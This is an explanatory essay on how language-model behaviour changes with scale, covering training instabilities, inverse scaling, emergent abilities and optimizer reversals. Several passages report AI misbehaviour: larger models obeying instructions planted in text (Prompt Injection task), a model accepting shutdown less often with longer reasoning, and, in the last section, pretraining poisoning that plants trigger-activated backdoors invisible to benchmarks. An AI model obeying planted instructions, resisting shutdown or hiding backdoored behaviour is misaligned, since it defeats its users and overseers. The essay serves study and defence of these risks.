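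This imbalance appeared early and did not ruin training, so it is not a small-scale version of Trinity's collapse. But it suggests that developers should examine each layer separately. Hernanz describes an example in Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained with AdamW. The busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2. The developers found this only while looking for the cause of a later divergence. They could have seen the load growing if they had tracked that layer, although they did not establish that it caused the divergence.

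A proxy run can also be too short to show a failure. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1 with Muon, the experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, one layer after another, until training diverged.

### Attention logits under Muon

Muon has also brought back the problem that Wortsman and colleagues studied with AdamW. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update equally strong in every direction it acts in, whereas a few directions dominate a typical Adam update. Many developers have adopted Muon because models trained with it learn more from each token.

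*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model's developers used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention logits soon passed 1,000, a level that often leads to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence. The researchers suspect that an update with many strong directions is more likely to reinforce a direction in which the weights are already large. Attention magnifies the effect because it multiplies query weights by key weights, so doubling both quadruples the logit.

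The usual remedy, normalising queries and keys, did not suit Kimi K2's design, which saves memory by never computing the keys in full when the finished model runs. The developers introduced QK-Clip instead. After each update, the program checks the largest logit in every attention head, one of the parallel units that perform attention. If the logit is above 100, it shrinks that head's query and key weights. For a logit of 400, it would multiply both by 0.5, which brings the logit back to 100.

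Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of the heads at least once during the first 70,000 steps and never afterwards. The proxy was useful because the 53-billion-parameter run revealed the danger at about a twentieth of the final size, and the developers tracked the right quantity and had a remedy ready before the target run. They also tested a much stricter limit of 30 on a 3-billion-parameter model and found almost no effect on the loss.

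MuonClip, which combines Muon and QK-Clip, is now available in standard training software, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes. But the remedy can fail when the architecture changes. Motif Technologies used it for a 314-billion-parameter model in which several query heads share one key head. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that dividing the correction equally between queries and keys repeatedly shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, until their weights approached zero. The company noticed this in preliminary experiments and shifted more of the correction to the queries. With four query heads per key head, its rule would multiply the queries by 0.40 and the keys by 0.63 in the example above, which still reduces the logit from 400 to 100.

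Motif's developers also had a problem that they attribute to the model's full scale and depth. Some connections between layers could multiply a signal by up to two, and repeated amplification through the model's 53 layers produced extremely large values. The developers gradually lowered the maximum multiplier to one during training. Measuring these values layer by layer in a shallower model might have revealed the trend, since the amplification builds with each layer.

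Clipping limits the size of the logits but not how fast they change. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, point out that the change in a logit over one step is approximately:

Δ(logit) ≈ (query·Δkey + Δquery·key) / √d

Large queries therefore amplify any change in the keys, and large keys amplify any change in the queries. muP's adjustment to attention is fixed in advance, so it does not change as the weights grow during a long run. In tests on models with about 1 billion parameters, clipping failed to keep training stable at the highest learning rate, 0.03. Lowering the queries' learning rate as the key weights grew, and vice versa, kept it stable. The tests lasted only 5,000 steps and used one model design and one dataset, so they don't show that clipping would fail in a frontier run at ordinary learning rates.

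### Encoders that got worse at 1 billion parameters

A model can also deteriorate without any sign of it in the loss or the attention logits. BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as search or classification. It learns by predicting words that have been hidden from it. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) trained eight BERT models with between 77 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They then froze each model and tested how well simple classifiers could use its output.

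The larger models predicted hidden words better, but their output became less useful. In tests of this, the two largest did worse than the smallest, which had about a tenth as many parameters. At about 1 billion parameters, BERT averaged 63.0 on a group of language tasks, and changing the random seeds, learning rate and batch size raised this only to 64.6. Electra, an encoder that learns to spot replaced words, scored 66.5 at first and 80.4 after further tuning.

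The Electra result suggests that some of these failures come from settings that do not transfer, and that a larger model could work well with different ones. For BERT, Dervishi and colleagues blame a design in which the same layers both represent the text and reconstruct the missing words. Their new model, CrossBERT, separates these tasks and scored 81.0 at about the same size. However, a 2-billion-parameter BERT with different settings recovered to 72.2, so the decline does not simply continue as the model grows.

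A developer who followed only the loss would have expected the larger BERT models to be better. On several tasks, the frozen output had already begun to get worse in smaller models, so testing it at every size would have revealed the decline before the billion-parameter run.

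## The Inverse Scaling Prize: tasks on which larger models did worse

As BERT models grew, they predicted hidden words better but produced less useful output. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which ordinary language models similarly do worse as they grow and their loss improves, a pattern called inverse scaling. The organisers suspected that learning to predict human text also teaches models some undesirable behaviours.

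### The contest

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize submitted at least 300 test items, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from GPT-3 models of several sizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The organisers then ran the items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that no one could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The organisers also had people check the answers, because labelling correct answers as wrong can make larger models appear to do worse. The checkers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers on every winning task.

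The contest attracted 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. No entry won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, largely because entrants had not shown convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. Since the contest was a search for exceptions, its results can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. The table gives one item for each, slightly shortened:

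| Proposed cause | Task | Item | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following memorised text over instructions | Memo Trap | Write a quote ending in "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow… | heavy | fonder |
| Imitating bad patterns in the training data | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, it is a dog. John has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
| Solving an easier distractor task | NeQA | A beagle is not a type of… (dog or pigeon) | pigeon | dog |
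| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He played and won $5. Was that the right decision? | No | Yes |

In Memo Trap, a larger model has memorized the proverb more thoroughly, so it is less likely to depart from it. Modus Tollens is a valid form of argument that people often get wrong, so the training text probably contains many examples of the mistake. The steep decline on this task is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correct answer to every item was "Yes" and a general shift from answering "Yes" to answering "No" would lower accuracy from 100% to zero.

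NeQA adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. Small models can't handle the format and answer at random, while larger ones answer as if the "not" were missing, for example by choosing "dog" when asked what a beagle is not.

Hindsight Neglect shows the model ten solved examples before asking whether David was right to take a bet. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he should have declined it. But in all ten examples, the people with good odds won and those with bad odds lost. The examples therefore fit both the rule of judging a bet by its odds and the rule of judging it by its result, and the second is easier to apply.

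### Trends that turned

Google researchers soon tested the winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models whose largest member had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, report that only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. Two of the tasks show how badly a developer could have misjudged the larger models. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 50%:

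| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |

Each model is roughly eight times as large as the one before, so a straight line plotted against the logarithm of size rises or falls by about the same amount at each step. On Hindsight Neglect, a line through the two smallest models reaches zero before 62 billion parameters, where the actual score was 44.8%. On NeQA, the same method predicts about 49% at 62 billion, 20 points too high. A new line through the 8-billion and 62-billion models would predict about 11% at 540 billion, 29 points too low. NeQA has only 300 items, so its first small rise could be chance, but a flat line would also have failed to predict the later fall.

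Wei and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it directly, that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium models can do only the distractor task, and large models can ignore it. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on all four tasks that had still shown a decline became U-shaped or flat. An upward turn didn't mean a task was solved, since the largest PaLM model still did worse on NeQA than the smallest.

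Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4, whose final loss it had forecast accurately, scored 100%. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as its predecessors, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about it.

Performance can also improve with scale at first and then get worse, as it did on Prompt Injection, another winning task. The model has to copy sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Loss fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, by which point models could copy reliably. It then rose, apparently because larger models began to obey the planted instructions. A developer who tested only small proxies would have seen steady improvement and missed that larger models were easier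 to hijack.

### Declines with size in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find inverse scaling, but often in narrow parts of a test. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models from four families on questions about images. They compared larger and smaller models within each family on each category of question, and counted inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In 87% of the affected categories, accuracy rose and fell as models got larger instead of falling steadily.

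Many of the 375 cases may be due to chance. Only 133 were statistically significant, even before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. The evidence is stronger for the 13 categories where the pattern appeared in at least three model families. Some gaps were also too large to dismiss, such as on a jigsaw task where the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 84%, 22 points more than the 32-billion-parameter version. But models in one family can differ in their training data and image-processing parts, so size may not be the cause.

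*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text models. On 115 benchmark problems, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The problems were selected because they showed this gap, so its size means little. The paper also links the models' ranking to the length of their answers.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a decline with a clearer mechanism. They gave models the early figures from simulated epidemics and asked for a range of forecasts. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and forecast quality. When growth was linear but ended in the same kind of crash, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models recognised exponential growth and extended it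 further, so their highest forecasts were far too high once growth stopped.

Because capability and size can differ, Merrill and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Greater size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. Telling models what the numbers represented reversed the trend for COVID-19 cases but made no difference for hyperinflation.

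Whether more capable models did worse also depended on the scoring rule. On forecasts about a simulated strategy game, they did worse when the researchers scored the whole range of possible values (−0.42) but better when the researchers scored yes-or-no questions about the same games (+0.45). A developer who used only the yes-or-no score would have missed the decline.

### Declines with longer reasoning

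Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how long this reasoning runs. When a model does worse with longer reasoning, the developer can measure the decline directly on the finished model, without extrapolating from small proxies.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematics inserted. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. In answers to questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

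The researchers used two methods to measure how reasoning length affects accuracy, and the results sometimes disagreed. In the first, they set a reasoning budget. In the second, they let the model choose how long to reason, then ranked five answers to the same question by length. On logic puzzles, o3-mini and o4-mini did better with larger budgets, but when they chose their own length, their longest answers were less accurate. A model may write more because it is already having trouble with a question, so the budget experiments are better evidence of whether length itself reduces accuracy.

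Gema and colleagues also tested three 2025 models on nine of the original prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made little difference, and all three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

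### When the better optimizer changes

If two training choices swap rank between small and large models, a developer who relied on small experiments will have chosen the wrong recipe. Such a reversal is more directly relevant to a design space than a declining test score, which describes the finished model.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used optimizers in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They trained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters on between 150 million and 154 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset), using two datasets of mathematics, one of instructions and one about music. The project took nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

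Fine-tuning teaches a model something new but makes it forget some of what it knew. Li and colleagues measured loss on both the new data and the original kind of text, over a wide range of fine-tuning settings, to see which optimizer offered the better trade-off. Muon did when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did when there was enough, even though Muon still had the lower pretraining loss.

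The crossover came sooner in larger models. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10 in the 600-million-parameter model. If a developer trained both models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, Muon would do better in the small model and AdamW in the large one. A developer who used the small model as a proxy would therefore choose the wrong optimizer for the large one, even with the ratio held constant.

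In ICH's terms, tokens per parameter is not a scale-independent parameter for this decision. The total amount of text might be closer to scale-independent, since the two crossovers correspond to 9.6 billion and 6 billion tokens, but two points on one dataset are not enough to establish that.

### Why the ranking reverses

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily fine-tuning can upset a model's predictions. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They define the margin-to-spread ratio as:

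ρ = (correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of the wrong logits

Suppose one model gives the correct token a logit of 12, and its wrong tokens' logits average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so ρ is 2.5. A second model gives the correct token a logit of 8, and its wrong tokens' logits also average 2 but with a standard deviation of 2, so ρ is 3. The second model has a smaller margin, but fewer of its wrong tokens have logits close to the correct token's. Pretraining loss does not fully capture this difference.

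They analysed the ratio in a simple memory, a single matrix that stores pairs of random vectors as facts. They compared Muon with plain gradient descent, which is easier to analyse than AdamW. If γ is the number of facts per dimension of the matrix, then after one training step and for large γ:

ρ (gradient descent) / ρ (Muon) ≈ 1.18·(1 − 0.9/γ)

The result is about 1.07 at ten facts per dimension and 1.17 at a hundred. Part of the spread under gradient descent does not depend on the number of facts, so that part matters less as the number grows. Simulations of 10,000 steps showed the same trend, with Muon ahead when there were few facts and behind when there were many. In the real language models, Muon also had the higher ratio with little data, and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot.

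The theory covers one step of a different optimizer in a much simpler system, so the match with real models is the stronger evidence, but those models are far smaller than frontier models. Extending the crossover trend to a trillion parameters would repeat the kind of extrapolation that failed on NeQA.

Training length also affects other comparisons of optimizers, even those based only on pretraining loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that another optimizer, Soap, overtook Muon when models trained on at least eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. Poor tuning could also put the optimizers in almost any order. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that in models with 1.2 billion parameters, a modified Muon's advantage over AdamW grew with longer training. A developer therefore can't assume that a result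 for one version of an optimizer applies to the next.

### Predicting a turn

The proposed causes of inverse scaling are less useful for predicting how larger models will behave than the theory of thermal runaway is for larger reactors. McKenzie and colleagues thought performance on tasks with distractors or misleading examples was likely to start improving once models could do the harder, intended task, but they found it difficult to make predictions from the other two causes. The largest PaLM model scored about 90% on both tasks with misleading examples, but performance had started improving on only two of the four distractor tasks by that size. GPT-4 later did well on a third. The proposed causes did not show in advance how large a model had to be for performance to improve.

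A score well below chance can show that a model is consistently applying a wrong rule. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, got only 20% on Hindsight Neglect, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who identifies the rule can ask whether a more capable model would stop applying it, which is more informative than extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

Developers still need to check the direction of a trend at scale, and a verification protocol for a training run should list a possible reversal among the scale-dependent risks. For an optimizer, the developer would compare the candidates at several model sizes, with the planned amount of text, and after fine-tuning. If the leading optimizer's advantage shrinks as model size increases, another may soon overtake it. Comparing margin-to-spread ratios could take less compute because it needs no fine-tuning runs, but the ranking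 by this ratio does not always reverse at the same amount of data as the ranking by performance after fine-tuning.

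## Emergent abilities: sudden gains and the dispute over their cause

On the inverse-scaling tasks, small models showed a trend that reversed at larger sizes. On other tasks, small models show almost no trend, with scores staying close to chance across a wide range of sizes, and then a larger model does much better.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argues that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. It gives examples from several families of language models. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, points to a list of 137 emergent abilities.

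### Three-digit addition

One of the earliest examples is GPT-3's ability to add two three-digit numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives scores for eight sizes of the model, each with solved examples in the prompt. The compute figures come from Wei and colleagues:

| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
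| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

Between the first model and the sixth, compute grew about 53-fold, but the score rose by less than one percentage point. A straight line through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would predict a score of about 1.5% for the largest model.

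The table can't show how sudden the rise was. Most steps roughly double or triple the compute, but the last one multiplies it by almost 14, and no one trained a GPT-3 model in between.

The threshold also depends on how a model is built and trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did about as well as guessing, while PaLM with 62 billion did better. They suggest that PaLM's training data and architecture may explain this. In 2022 no model beat guessing on dozens of other tasks, including a Python programming challenge, though language models now routinely write Python.

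### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is *k* tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then:

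probability of a correct answer = *p*^*k*

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

In a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors on average, but raises the share of perfect answers by only 11 points. Raising accuracy again to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors and raises that share by 49 points. Researchers would therefore see the biggest improvement early if they counted wrong tokens, but late if they counted perfect answers.

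The loss on a token is −ln *p*, so the probability of a correct answer can also be written as e^(−*k*·loss). If the loss falls along a smooth power law as models grow, the score stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs quickly. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a law of the same form to benchmark scores.

Small test sets make the gain look even more sudden. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability.

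Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact matching with the number of token edits needed to correct the answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. Even the smallest models did better than chance when they kept exact matching but added many more questions. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

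They then found that two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that a co-author of the 2022 paper had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use those two scores on tasks that show no jump. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a two-way question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

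Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. In small image-reconstruction networks, average error fell steadily as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

### How much the scoring explains

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Even for GPT-3's arithmetic, their evidence has a gap because they could test only four model sizes, none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, where most of the rise in the table above occurs.

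That table allows a rough check. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. It would be 0.11 for the smallest model, about what guessing would give, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. The scoring rule therefore accounts for much of the flat stretch. But accuracy per digit would still have doubled between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, whereas the previous doubling took a 53-fold increase in compute. The calculation is crude because errors are not independent and GPT-3's tokens do not correspond to single digits.

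The two sides also disagree about whether partial credit removes the jumps. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks using measures that give credit for partly correct text, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference, and found that the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scores on BLEU and a similar measure, ROUGE-L-Sum, also change sharply with small changes in the error rate. For example, a three-word answer scores zero on BLEU even if it is perfect, because it contains no four-word sequence to match.

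Even where the scoring rule fully explains a jump, the jump may still matter. A program with one wrong token in ten usually doesn't run, and getting most of the digits right doesn't help someone who needs a correct sum. A regulator may likewise need to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task in full. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the outcome of interest in practical and policy settings is often all-or-nothing.

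A smooth curve drawn afterwards is not a forecast, and a small error in predicting per-token accuracy can cause a large error in predicting task success. If a developer predicts that the next model will get 90% of tokens right and it gets 95%, success on ten-token answers will be 60% instead of the expected 35%. The problem is worse for longer answers. At 100 tokens, per-token accuracy of 95% gives less than 1% success, while 99% gives 37%.

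Wei and colleagues had already found smooth improvement underlying the jumps in score. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answer fell even at model sizes where scores stayed flat. But on the three multiple-choice tasks among them, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at about the size where accuracy rose. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from the loss curves how to predict that size. The dispute is therefore more about whether developers can use gradual improvement to predict a jump than about whether gradual improvement occurs.

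### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some jumps remain under continuous measures. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to correct answers on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and scores on both still rose suddenly. Lourie and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier work that well-chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity in scaling trends.

Abilities may emerge suddenly because the model learns a particular mechanism at a particular moment. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned the attention patterns a task required. The timing was partly random, even though overall training dynamics were smooth.

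Chance also affects which models acquire an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds and varied depth and width separately. At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers, others mostly could not, and few fell in between. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually as the models grew.

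This can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 95%, and a developer trains one model at each. The most likely result (36%) is that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed. The chance that only the largest succeeds is 24%. Two developers using the same recipe could therefore report different thresholds, and neither would see that the probability had risen steadily.

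The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in the answer. That loss changes continuously as the model's predictions change, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the two groups.

The researchers did find one real threshold. One-layer models, however wide, perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. In both cases, most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. These results partly support Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a task with several sequential steps may need a minimum number of layers.

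Training hundreds of large language models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by replacing the final attention layer and output layer of existing Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then continuing training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, they all scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all reached that score with 10%.

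The split also appeared in the loss, where it was statistically significant. But these models differed only in the layers the researchers had reset and in their later training. Much of the difference between the two groups came from whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is much simpler than learning the knowledge that MMLU tests.

If an ability appears in only some runs, training more proxies can reveal it early. For an ability that appears in 5% of runs at the proxy's size, a developer who trains 59 proxies has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 5% for a developer who trains only one. Training more one-layer models would not have helped, because none of them could learn the task.

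### Forecasting the jump

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast jumps using only models that had not yet made them. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task brings the jump forward, so that it appears in weaker models, and that more examples bring it further forward. They describe a score as:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, and A sets how fast the score rises. E is the loss at which it starts to rise. With D examples for fine-tuning, E follows approximately:

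E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. They fitted both formulas together, then extended the second down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning, which they compared with results from 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models.

To see how early the method could work, they repeated the fit without the most advanced copies. The forecasts still succeeded with up to 4.3 times less pretraining compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, and up to 3.9 times less on GSM8K. The figure was 2.3 times on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

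Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which can be a wide margin. In another of their examples, lowering the loss by 0.15 corresponds to enlarging Meta's LLaMA 2 from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, a forecast could be wrong by more than a factor of two in model size and still count as successful. The same error would matter less for smaller models, whose loss falls faster as they grow.

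In the LLaMA 2 example, even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The method predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues could not check this because no larger LLaMA 2 model existed. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model, or it may reveal an ability the model already has but does not use.

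Finer-grained measures have forecast performance at much larger scales, but only where small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, for example, used models with at most a thousandth of its compute. As successes become rarer, measuring them soon takes too many attempts. In the ten-token example, a model with per-token accuracy of 0.5 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and one with 0.2 about once in ten million. Van Adrichem and colleagues avoided this problem by giving small models hints, and forecast a GSM8K score with a thousandth of the target model's compute.

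Researchers can also fit trends across many families of public models instead of training their own. Snell and colleagues cite work by Ruan and colleagues that uses correlations between families, and consider it complementary to their own method, but give no figure for how far ahead it can predict. König and colleagues explain why such fits are risky. Few large models have fully documented recipes, so researchers have to assume a simple relationship between scale and score, such as an S-shaped curve. Newer families also tend to differ from older ones in several ways at once, including how closely their training data resembles the benchmarks, so researchers could credit architecture or scale for an improvement that the data caused.

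The most precise recent forecasts predict when an ability will appear within a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" once predicts "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. Across 30 small language models with identical settings, the time when this head formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. This gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The method helps with monitoring a run that has already started, but it does not predict from a small model whether a large one will have the ability.

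### Experiments below the threshold

Developers usually want to predict when an ability will appear and to choose data and settings that encourage useful abilities or prevent dangerous ones. If the proxy lacks an ability under every recipe, its score is the same each time, so every change appears to have no effect. The same change might strongly affect the target model, but more of these proxy runs would not reveal it.

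A technique's effect on small models can also be the opposite of its effect on large ones. Wei and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them worse at new tasks if they had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at 68 billion. A developer who had tested the technique at 8 billion would have rejected it. Another team soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so size was not the only factor.

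Failure at one size can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. When given a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or training objective and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM model later succeeded without that change.

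The way around this limit is to find a precursor, something measurable in the proxy that changes along with the later ability. For example, Snell and colleagues tested two series of models that differed only in their pretraining data. The 3-billion-parameter models in both series did no better than chance on MMLU, but their results after fine-tuning correctly predicted which data would produce the ability sooner in larger models. Loss can also serve as a precursor if the candidate recipes use the same pretraining data.

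A developer can look for a precursor to an ability only after someone has thought of that ability. Abbott's chemists had not thought of ritonavir's second crystal form before it appeared, so they could not look for signs of it.

A precursor can also appear without the ability. Howe tested this with an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself. In ten runs where the model could not learn induction, the early attention head formed anyway and gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule, which combined the head with other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Howe could write that rule because researchers already understood how induction works, which is not true of most abilities a developer would want to forecast.

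## How many poisoned documents it takes at different model sizes

Developers can also misjudge a known danger if they assume that the wrong quantity stays constant as models grow. One example is data poisoning, which means planting harmful text in a model's training data. Some poisoned text creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so outsiders may be able to plant some of it.

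The quality attribute here is safety, which neither loss nor ordinary test scores measure. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned and clean models had average benchmark scores within one percentage point of each other after pretraining. The poisoned models almost never misbehaved unless the trigger was present. A developer who doesn't know the trigger is therefore unlikely to find a backdoor by testing the finished model, and depends heavily on controlling the data.

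Earlier research on data poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attacker would need more poisoned documents, and poisoning would get harder with scale.

### The 2025 experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They ran each combination with three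 random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers tried to plant a harmless behaviour in the model, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured it by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is very high for random text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

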